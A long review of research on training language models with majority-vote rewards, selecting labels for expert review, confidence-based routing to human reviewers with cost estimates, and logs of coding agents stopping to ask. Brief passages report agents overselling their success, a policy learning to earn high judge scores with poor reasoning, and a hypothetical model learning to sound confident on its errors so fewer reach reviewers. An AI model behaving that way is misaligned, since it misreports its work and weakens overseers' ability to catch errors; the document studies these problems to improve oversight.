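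The gains on AIME are odd, because at the start the vote picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still right. Suppose 32 samples contain one wrong answer four times, the right answer once and 27 other wrong answers, each less common than the first. The vote rewards the most common wrong answer, but the 27 others correctly get no reward, so 27 of the 32 rewards (84%) are right. All four positive rewards still went to a wrong answer, so a high share of right rewards is less reassuring than it sounds. *TRUER* (2026) makes the same objection after auditing this kind of training. It also found questions for which the right answer was among the 32 samples but the vote picked a different one.

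### How the vote collapses

Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer to a question 62.5% of the time and the right answer 37.5% of the time. The vote usually picks the wrong answer, and training makes that answer more likely. The next vote is more lopsided, so training reinforces the error again. If each round doubles the odds of the popular answer, its share rises from 62.5% to 77%, 87% and then 93%, and the right answer's share falls to 7%. The average reward is the share of samples that match the vote, so it rises throughout and looks like steady progress to a team that watches only the reward.

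He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, present a proof that training on majority votes drives the probability of the first majority answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof assumes that the majority never changes and that its share rises at every step. These assumptions aren't quite enough, since a share can keep rising and level off below 1, but the experiments are consistent with the conclusion. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, training on majority votes at first matched training on true answers. Then the voting reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the test scores fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

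Drawing more samples doesn't help when the policy prefers the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this source of error from an unlucky draw of samples, which more samples do remove. In the example above, the vote is wrong 78% of the time with nine samples and about 98% of the time with 65. Without outside supervision, the policy's consistent errors generally look the same as its consistent successes.

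Collapse also depends on the amount of data. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues never saw collapse with 128 questions or fewer and always saw it with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few questions without changing how it answers others. In one run, they chose 32 questions on which the vote was almost always wrong, and scores on two other benchmarks still rose, so a better test score is weak evidence that the votes are right.

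Researchers disagree about whether collapse is inevitable. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters trained stably without labels, with results comparable to training on true answers. Its method shifts learning away from the answer tokens and towards the reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in voted rewards push the model in a shared direction across a batch, since errors that don't share a direction would partly cancel. It describes when label-free training works as an open question.

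### Which label changes the training most

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the damage to wrong votes by training three versions of each model, one on true answers, one on votes, and one on votes with the wrong ones removed. The version trained on all the votes improved and then collapsed, and its votes became less accurate before its scores fell. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable.

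Removing the wrong votes requires knowing the answers, so the team works with a label budget. At each step it can get the true answers to some questions, up to a fixed share of questions, such as 20%, over the whole run. The goal is to maximize the highest score reached by any saved version of the model. This goal is generous because a run whose score later collapses is still judged by its peak, and because the team needs a graded test set to know which version to keep.

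To decide which labels to request, the paper defines the corrective advantage gap, which measures how far the true label would change the training signal. GRPO trains on standardised rewards called advantages, and the gap is the Euclidean distance between the advantages under the vote and those under the true label.

Suppose five of eight samples agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right. If the majority vote sets the rewards, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each wrong sample has an advantage of +0.77 and each right one has −1.29. With the true label, each right sample gets +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77, so one label exactly reverses the update for this question. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.66, the largest possible with eight samples.

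| Samples giving the popular wrong answer | Right samples | Other wrong samples | Gap | Effect of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.66 | Reverses the update |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4.88 | Rewards the one right sample |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.41 | Rewards the one right sample |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 | Cancels the update |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

If no sample is right, the true label gives every sample a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. Skipping the question has the same effect without using an expert. In the last row, all eight samples earn the same reward under either label, so the model again learns nothing. These are the self-consistent errors from the tests of repeated sampling, and an expert's label can't correct them under this scheme. The gap is also zero whenever the vote is right.

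The table suggests why disagreement is a poor guide to which questions to label. Semantic entropy is 0.66 for the five-three split and 2.08 when all eight answers differ, so a rule that labels the questions with the highest entropy selects those with scattered answers, where there may be no correct sample to reward.

### Trust, query or drop

The gap can't be calculated without the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to estimate it. Their method, CARE, gives the classifiers the model's internal activations for the question and for each sample, the sizes of the groups of matching answers, the sample lengths, and the share of samples that contain a usable answer.

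The first classifier estimates the probability that the vote is right. For the questions with the highest estimates, a quarter of each batch in most of the experiments, CARE keeps the votes as labels and multiplies the advantages by the estimated probability. For the remaining questions, the second classifier predicts how many of the samples outside the majority are right, and CARE uses this prediction to calculate the expected gap. CARE sends the questions with the largest expected gaps to the experts, up to the budget, and drops the rest, more than half of the batch, from training.

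The classifiers learn from labels the team buys during training. After a warm-up period, those labels cover only questions where the first classifier did not accept the vote, so it gets no correction when it accepts a wrong one. Buying labels for a few randomly chosen questions where it accepted the vote would fix this, as random audits do in ordinary review.

### Results with a fifth of the labels

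Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and Microsoft's Phi4-mini on about 17,400 mathematics questions, and separately on 4,500 logic puzzles about who is lying. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on puzzles with three to eight characters. The "true gap" column shows a rule that chose labels by the actual gap, which no team could do in practice. Every selection rule except CARE used votes as labels for the questions it didn't choose.

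| Task | Model | Votes only | Random 20% | Highest entropy 20% | Largest true gap 20% | CARE 20% | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Maths | Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Maths | Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 36.9% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Maths | Phi4-mini | 26.3% | 26.2% | 25.5% | 27.6% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
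| Puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 14.7% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| Puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 26.3% | 29.6% | 12.8% | 71.4% | 85.3% | 90.2% |
| Puzzles | Qwen3-8B | 9.4% | 10.5% | 29.8% | 82.9% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| Puzzles | Phi4-mini | 24.4% | 22.9% | 26.3% | 34.3% | 40.0% | 41.3% |

CARE finished within five points of full labelling in every case and roughly matched it in two. With Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, it also matched full labelling once the budget reached 40%.

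Labels for a random fifth of the questions were worth almost nothing on mathematics. On the puzzles, Qwen3-8B scored 12.4% before any training, so random labels combined with votes left it worse off. Choosing by entropy did better than random selection for that model but much worse for Qwen3-4B. (For Qwen3-1.7B on the puzzles, the published scores for entropy and for another rule, based on token probability, are identical for five of the six puzzle sizes. This looks like a copying error.)

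The table makes CARE's choice of labels look more important than it is. CARE beat even the rule that knew the true gaps, which better selection can't explain. It probably did so because it dropped most of the doubtful questions, while the other rules trained on votes for those questions, many of them wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave the other rules only their labelled mathematics questions and no votes, all of them improved, and CARE then beat most of them instead of all. The choice of labels still has some effect, since replacing the second classifier with random selection lowered CARE's scores. But a team that can't build the classifiers could get part of the benefit by not training on doubtful votes.

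The training runs were also short, at two passes through the mathematics data, or about 540 steps. The most stable voting runs of He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to collapse. CARE still trains on some votes, so a slower collapse might not have had time to appear.

### Other ways to combine labels and votes

*TraPO* (2025) trains on a fixed set of labelled questions alongside unlabelled ones, and reports results close to those from full labelling with 10% of the labels. The labelled set keeps part of the reward based on known correct answers, but *TraPO* doesn't choose new questions to label as the policy changes.

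*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) is closer to CARE. It requests labels for questions just beyond the model's ability and sorts the training data three ways. It reached 49.5% accuracy in 160 steps, compared with 49.2% for full labelling. Training on its labelled questions and all the unlabelled ones reached 48.9% but took 320 steps. Unlabelled questions helped in this study, whereas they hurt most of the rules that Wang and colleagues tested. This may be because the method in this study had already obtained labels for the questions on which votes are least reliable.

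A team can also avoid votes. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) selects questions once, before training, based on the model's activations as it answers each one a single time, and then trains only on true labels. The experts can do their work in one batch, but the selection can't adjust to errors that appear later.

Scarce labels can also help when rewards come from a language model's scores. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses these scores as rewards on unlabelled data. In its experiments, a policy trained without verified rewards sometimes learned to earn high scores with poor reasoning. Adding verified rewards on labelled data prevented this.

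### From answer keys to experts

In these experiments, a label is a short final answer that a program can compare with all eight samples, so one label grades the whole group. With summaries or legal advice, an expert might have to read all eight answers, which at $5 per review would raise the cost of grading a group from $5 to $40. Voting on free text would also introduce the grouping mistakes described earlier.

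The labels also came without delay, since the datasets already contained the answers. CARE's run with Qwen3-4B took about 22 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per step, and a 20% budget means requesting about 13 labels for each batch of 64 questions. Experts could hardly work that fast, so training would have to wait for them or use labels requested for an earlier version of the policy. Over the two passes, the budget comes to about 7,000 requests, or $35,000 at $5 each, although some would repeat a question already labelled.

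Real experts also make mistakes, and CARE sends them questions that the model often gets wrong. A wrong label that matches none of the samples does little harm, because every sample then earns zero. A wrong label does more damage when the expert shares the model's misconception and endorses its common wrong answer. Training then reinforces that answer at full weight, whereas CARE would have given a trusted vote less weight. The mistake also teaches the first classifier to trust similar votes. Wang and colleagues tested only perfect labels and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

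## Simulations that count the cost of review

Other researchers take answers a model has already given, use a rule to choose which ones a simulated reviewer checks, and count the resulting errors, reviews or dollars. They use these counts to measure how much better a confidence signal works than choosing answers at random.

### Picking a fifth of the tweets

In the disaster-monitoring study by dela Cruz and colleagues, four models labelled tweets from sixteen disasters. The models labelled each tweet from six of the disasters as useful or not useful for humanitarian aid, and each tweet from the other ten as containing one of five kinds of information. The disaster manager had time to check 20% of the tweets.

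To choose those tweets, the models either rated their confidence in each label separately, with the lowest 20% going to the manager, or read a list of 25, 50 or 100 labelled tweets and picked the 20% most likely to be wrong. The table gives the share of errors that reached the manager, averaged over disasters and calculated from the published accuracies. Checking a random 20% of tweets would catch 20% of the errors on average.

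| Model | Useful for aid: right before review | Errors caught, rated singly | Errors caught, list of 100 | Kind of information: right before review | Errors caught, rated singly | Errors caught, list of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% | 59% | 91% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 42% | 37% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 25% | 21% | 82% | 32% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 26% | 20% | 71% | 35–39% | 18% |

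Rating tweets one at a time beat random checking for all four models, but the improvement was large only for the two OpenAI models. With the list method, the two small models did about as well as random selection. Models often returned too many or too few tweets or altered the tweets' identifiers, and the selection changed when the researchers shuffled the list. Each list result is therefore a majority vote over up to ten shuffled prompts.

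Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For the Pakistan earthquake, GPT-4o's published accuracy after review is one point above the maximum possible with 20% review. For the California earthquake, one of Llama's list results is lower than its accuracy before review, which can't happen if the manager corrects every error.

The California tweets also show why it's worth trying baselines other than random checking. Giving every tweet the more common label would have been correct for 84% of them with no review. GPT-4o mini reached only 80% accuracy after the manager had checked the 20% of its labels with the lowest confidence.

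### How much review a reliability target takes

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set a target result and measured how much review it took to reach it. They ran 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record and gave a verdict of yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", along with its confidence. Verdicts with confidence below a threshold went to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time.

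The researchers aimed for 76% of the final verdicts, both released and reviewed, to be right. They chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, using a statistical lower bound. To allow for luck in choosing the threshold, they required 81% on the first half. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed the test with this 5-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

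Chatrath and colleagues don't compare these results with random review, but their assumptions allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5% of the first half without help, and they assume that reviewed verdicts are right 90% of the time. Random review would therefore have to cover (81 − 72.5) ÷ (90 − 72.5), or about 49%, of the cases to reach 81% accuracy. When stated confidence decided which cases to review, Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of the second half to review.

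| Agent's model | Right without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Random review needed | Review triggered by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 37% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 49% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 0.64 | 47% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 48% | 39.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 62% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 62% | 61.9% |
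| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 53% | 100% |

For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, confidence saved about 40% of the reviews that random selection would have needed. GPT-5.4 was as accurate as Sonnet 5, but its confidence ranked its verdicts less well and saved only about 18%. Across all 16 agents, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a team can't infer how much review a model will need from its benchmark score.

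The last two rows result from tied scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the first half. Qwen had the best AUROC of any agent, but its nearest usable threshold sent 61.9% of cases to review and made 87% of final verdicts correct, far more than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues did not try breaking the ties at random.

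A target of 76% isn't demanding when Opus 5 gets 75.7% with no review. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review for more than 90% of its cases, though the assumption about the reviewer explains much of that. The 5-point margin raises the target on the first half to 90%, the same accuracy assumed for the clinician, so the rule can release verdicts only if they are as reliable as the clinician's.

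The researchers also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each threshold would still have passed the test. It was 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4, and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so Luna's threshold would have failed with a clinician who was right 88% of the time. When a model's confidence ranks its answers well, the result therefore also depends less on the reviewers' accuracy.

### What graded answers add to raw confidence

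For some models, stated confidence contains almost no information about whether an answer is right. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that MedGemma, an open medical model, gave the same confidence for 96% of the images of colorectal tissue it was tested on. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on one set of images and 0.53 on another, so using it to choose images for review did about as well as random choice on the first set and slightly better on the second. Choosing by the predicted tissue type alone did better on both sets. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain scans, cites audits in which medical models had an average confidence between 0.82 and 0.97 on wrong answers.

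Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, examined what a hospital gains by grading some answers of its own. They tested nine confidence signals, including token probabilities, P(True), a stated score from 0 to 100, and four probes trained on ordinary photographs. Five open models answered questions about three sets of medical images. They then used bounds like those in the section on theory to look for thresholds at which they could be 95% sure that no more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong.

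Without graded answers, a hospital has to guess the threshold. With a fixed cutoff of 0.8, more than 20% of accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, image set and probe that had any accepted answers. Grading some answers and picking the loosest threshold that met the target on them wasn't much safer. Thresholds chosen this way missed the target on new questions in 409 of 778 cases across all the sample sizes and models tested, compared with 1 of 210 for thresholds chosen with the statistical bound.

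Safe thresholds can still leave people to review most answers. When the researchers used one threshold for all five models, the models' stated confidence scores didn't allow any answers to be accepted without review on any of the three image sets. The best signal, based on token probabilities, allowed 11.5% to be accepted on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, and none on the pathology images.

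A hospital would normally use one model, and the results were much stronger for the better models. The hospital can use all its graded answers to set a threshold for an existing probe, or use half to train a new probe on medical questions and the other half to set the threshold. The table gives the share of SLAKE answers that the hospital could accept at a 20% error rate after grading 1,000 questions, using one of the stronger probes.

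| Model | Accuracy | All 1,000 set the threshold | Half train a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

With only 500 graded questions, the better choice for Qwen3-VL reversed. Using all 500 to set the threshold supported 48.7% of its answers, while splitting them between training a probe and setting the threshold supported 5.1%, because 250 questions were too few to certify a threshold. Whether to train a probe therefore depends on both the model and the number of labels.

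At $5 per graded answer, 1,000 labels cost $5,000. If the hospital then accepts 65% of Qwen3-VL's answers without review, it recovers that cost after about 1,540 new questions. Releasing answers that are wrong 20% of the time is cheaper than reviewing them only if an error costs less than five reviews. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the best model could release 26.9% of its SLAKE answers, and with a 5% limit no method could certify any threshold.

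As in the benchmark tests, some of the gain from a new probe comes from learning which questions are hard. On SLAKE, a classifier that saw only the question had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the original probe and 0.84 for the newly trained one. But with one threshold for all five models, the question-only classifier supported releasing 13.3% of answers, compared with 37.6% for the new probe. Knowing which questions are usually easy helped rank answers overall but was a poor guide to which ones were safe enough to release.

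### A second model that predicts the errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small linear model to predict when a language model doing content moderation would misjudge whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. Its inputs were the token probabilities of the decision, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had chosen one of two "inconclusive" labels, one for missing evidence and one for unclear rules. The linear model needed about 3,500 graded decisions for text and 800 for video.

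The text test had about 900 decisions from each language model, 150 of them wrong. For GPT-4o mini, the best rule based on token probabilities alone sent 331 decisions to review. The published scores imply that this caught about 117 errors. The trained predictor sent 148 decisions to review and caught about 105 errors. Reviewing 148 decisions at random would have caught about 25.

For GPT-4o, the predictor ranked decisions about as well as token probabilities did (AUROC 0.906 compared with 0.905), but it sent far fewer to review (151 compared with 275) because its threshold fell in a different place. On the video test, it ranked better than token probabilities for only three of nine models. Graded decisions are therefore useful for placing the threshold even when they don't improve the ranking.

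Bachar and colleagues also estimated costs in dollars, pricing reviews from the reviewers' hourly pay and errors from the business a company loses when customers leave. By these estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. They report that GPT-4o mini's decisions cost $38 with the predictor and $132 with the best rule based on token probabilities. Releasing every decision without review would have cost $127.

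Those savings are too large because the cost formula credits each caught error twice. Catching an error already saves its cost, since it no longer counts as missed, but the formula then subtracts that cost again. The published figures fit this formula. If each error counts once, the predictor's 148 reviews and roughly 45 missed errors cost about $118, only $9 less than releasing everything. After the same correction, only two of the seven models still show a saving. A threshold chosen with the corrected formula would probably do slightly better, since it would send fewer decisions to review.

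At these prices, review pays for itself only when a decision is at least 64% likely to be wrong. About 71% of the decisions the predictor flagged for GPT-4o mini were wrong, so most of the money saved by catching errors went to paying reviewers. The same 148 reviews would save much more if errors were more expensive. If an error costs five times as much as a review, this rule costs half as much as releasing every decision without review.

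The rule is also worse than full review when errors are expensive enough. With the $5 review and $100 error from earlier sections, its 148 reviews and 45 missed errors cost $5,240, while reviewing all 900 decisions costs $4,500. The rule is cheaper than both full review and no review only when an error costs about 1.4 to 17 times as much as a review. A better signal would widen that range, and a team can estimate the range before it builds anything.

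### Telling the model what errors cost

A model could also decide for itself which cases people review, by weighing its confidence against the costs. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this with eight models on four kinds of recorded human decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt usually included a statistic indicating how accurate a prediction was likely to be in cases of that kind.

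When the prompt gave no costs, the models differed widely in how readily they sent cases for review. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would send half of its cases. It was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5 nano, and Llama 3.3 would have sent more than half even at 100%. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The right threshold depends on the costs, so none of these is wrong in itself, but a team that changes models may find its review queue several times longer or shorter.

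The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for passing the case on, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% confident. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
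| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs and time to reason about them, but the tests with reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others. The share of right choices also doesn't measure money saved, because some wrong choices cost more than others. If a review costs $5 and an error $20, acting on a prediction that is 74% likely to be right costs an average of 20 cents more than reviewing it, while acting on one that is 55% likely to be right costs $4 more.

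Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples raised its score to almost 100%, including on film recommendations, which the training had left out. But the examples taught it to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%.

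That average covers six cost ratios, and most of them were easy. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, so any guess around 80% leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and the model's invented probability led it to act on almost every case, where it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one, so a team using this approach would still need graded answers to estimate it.

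### What the simulations assume

None of the five studies had a person review the flagged answers. Their other assumptions also differ, so their savings are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Reviewer | Cost of an error | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dela Cruz and colleagues | Always right | Not priced | None |
| Bachar and colleagues | Always right | About 1.6 reviews | About 800 to 3,500 |
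| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Always right | 4 reviews in the prompt tests | None for prompts, if the accuracy is known |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Not modelled | Not priced | 1,000 in the table above |
| Chatrath and colleagues | Right 90% of the time | Not priced | 375 to set the threshold, 375 to test it |

If reviewers missed a fixed share of errors, random review and confidence-based review would lose the same proportion of their benefit, so confidence-based review would keep its relative advantage. That advantage shrinks if reviewers do worse on answers with low model confidence, which seems likely for the disaster tweets. Dela Cruz and colleagues examined some of the tweets the models had flagged and found that many contained several kinds of information and could fit more than one label, so people may disagree about them too.

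Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may face harder cases, but their main calculation assumes the clinician is 90% accurate on every reviewed case. A team could check whether its own experts are less accurate on low-confidence answers by having them review a mix of low-confidence and randomly chosen answers, without telling them which are which.

All of the routing studies also applied their thresholds to answers that the models had already written. That is reasonable for a fixed model but not for one that continues to train on rewards that depend on review. Suppose further training taught GPT-4o mini to sound confident on 30 of the 105 errors that the moderation predictor caught. A team that tracked only the cost of review would record an improvement because the queue would shrink from 148 decisions to 118, even though missed errors would rise from 45 to 75.

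## Records of deployed agents and studies of human reviewers

The simulations of review assumed that a person is told when a model is unsure and then checks the answer properly. Logs of coding agents give some evidence about the first assumption, and experiments with people test the second.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a user's request until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls this stretch of work a turn, and compares questions with interruptions in 500,000 interactive sessions. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the sessions, so Claude classified them, including why the work stopped.

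Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic plots the rates in a chart. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, puts the rates on the most complex goals at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

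| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was taking too long, was stuck or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
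| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic suggests that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but admits that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The table supports that caution, because none of the five common reasons is doubt about whether the finished work is right. An agent can need a password or permission while being certain of its work. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so how often it asks partly reflects that training. Anthropic is also describing its own product and using its own model as the judge.

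### The same agent in independent logs

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Interruptions were therefore more common than requests for clarification, the reverse of what Anthropic found.

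The interruption rates are fairly close, with Anthropic's ranging from about 5% for new users to 9% for experienced ones. The studies therefore differ mainly in how often the agent asks questions. The Stanford group's turns were shorter, with a median of 20 seconds compared with Anthropic's 45, which left less time for a question to come up. The developers in the Stanford study were also early adopters who chose to take part. The two teams may have counted questions differently too, because an agent that offers a choice between approaches isn't necessarily asking for clarification.

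In these logs, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly 15 times as often as the agent asked a question. A language model assigned these labels, and some corrections may reflect taste rather than error, but the labels still give a rough picture of the mistakes agents made without asking a question. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically find errors only when they inspect the output. They also cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions.

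The agent asked the user questions about equally often no matter how much of the code it wrote. Baumann and colleagues call it vibe coding when the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the user commits (saves to the project). An automatic scanner found that these commits introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent shared the writing. Yet users kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, 65.0% compared with 55.9%. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could be because the code was better or because users scrutinized it less. The higher rate of vulnerabilities makes less scrutiny the more likely explanation, at least for security.

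### What a count of stops leaves out

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns, would go wrong in 200 of them, and stops to ask in 160. If it stops at random, about 32 of those stops will be on turns where it would have gone wrong. If it tends to stop when it is likely to go wrong, the figure might be 120. The agent stops equally often in both cases, but it is far more useful to an overseer in the second.

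A team could tell the two apart by letting a copy of the agent continue past a random sample of its stops and grading the results. It would also have to grade a random sample of turns in which the agent didn't stop. The e-commerce labelling study described earlier included graded items from every route, so its router could be evaluated. Neither set of Claude Code logs contains equivalent grades.

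Anthropic's data on its own staff come closest to measuring outcomes. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and better models could have produced both trends regardless of when the agent chose to stop.

The records are also concentrated in software engineering, which makes up nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface. No other field accounts for more than a few percent. Code is easy to run and test, but Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. These records are therefore least informative about the fields where expert review is scarcest.

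### How checking changes with practice

When Anthropic gathered these data, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. New users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, so Anthropic argues that users are moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than giving up oversight. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave after ten. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene.

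On the public interface, Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. An overseer would want people involved more often on the complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person when none was involved.

Users don't always check the steps they approve. They approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A test with planted dangers suggests that this isn't simply because nearly all the actions were fine. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to a secondhand report on Hyrax, another vendor's blog. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they may read a single plan more carefully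 than a long run of small requests.

If experts caught only 13.6% of the errors in a review queue, the 200 reviews in the earlier example would correct about 15 of the 110 errors sent to them. People paid to review would probably do much better, especially when more than half of the queue is wrong. The 13.6% figure is more worrying for a team with a high threshold. At the 0.95 threshold from the earlier cost example, many of the answers in the queue may have about a 90% chance of being right. Reviewers would then spend most of their time confirming correct work, which is when attention tends to lapse.

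Waiting for people also slows agents down. In an internal study described by Inc. Russia, agents at Anthropic spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. By August 2026, the agents' combined working hours were six times those of the staff. By the study's estimate, even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Each extra stop for review adds to the backlog, which gives users a reason to approve quickly or switch approval off.

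### People who see a model's confidence

A reviewer may also misjudge an answer because of how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) defines human confidence as the probability a person gives to an answer being right, based only on the model's wording. The calibration gap is the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between human confidence and the model's internal confidence. If the ECE is 0.25 for human confidence and 0.05 for the model's, the gap is 0.20.

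Mark Steyvers and colleagues at UC Irvine (2025) report that people generally overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. They also describe a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. They found that adjusting the model's explanations can help readers judge how uncertain an answer is. However, the adjusted explanations can convey only the model's own uncertainty, so a reader would still get a confident explanation of an error the model makes consistently.

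Showing people the uncertainty directly has had weaker effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered difficult medical questions with a model's help. Some saw uncertainty marked on each token, others for relations within the answer, and others for the output as a whole.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 65.7% |
| Uncertainty for each token | 64.8% |
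| Uncertainty for relations | 64.6% |
| Uncertainty for the whole output | 61.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the displays didn't significantly change how long people took or what they thought of the system. The study's explanation is that the model's uncertainty scores were probably overconfident and the questions were hard for the participants. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and being very confident, but got only 50% right. The result therefore doesn't show whether the problem was the displays or the scores themselves. If the scores ranked answers as badly as many of those in the benchmark tests, no way of displaying them would have helped much.

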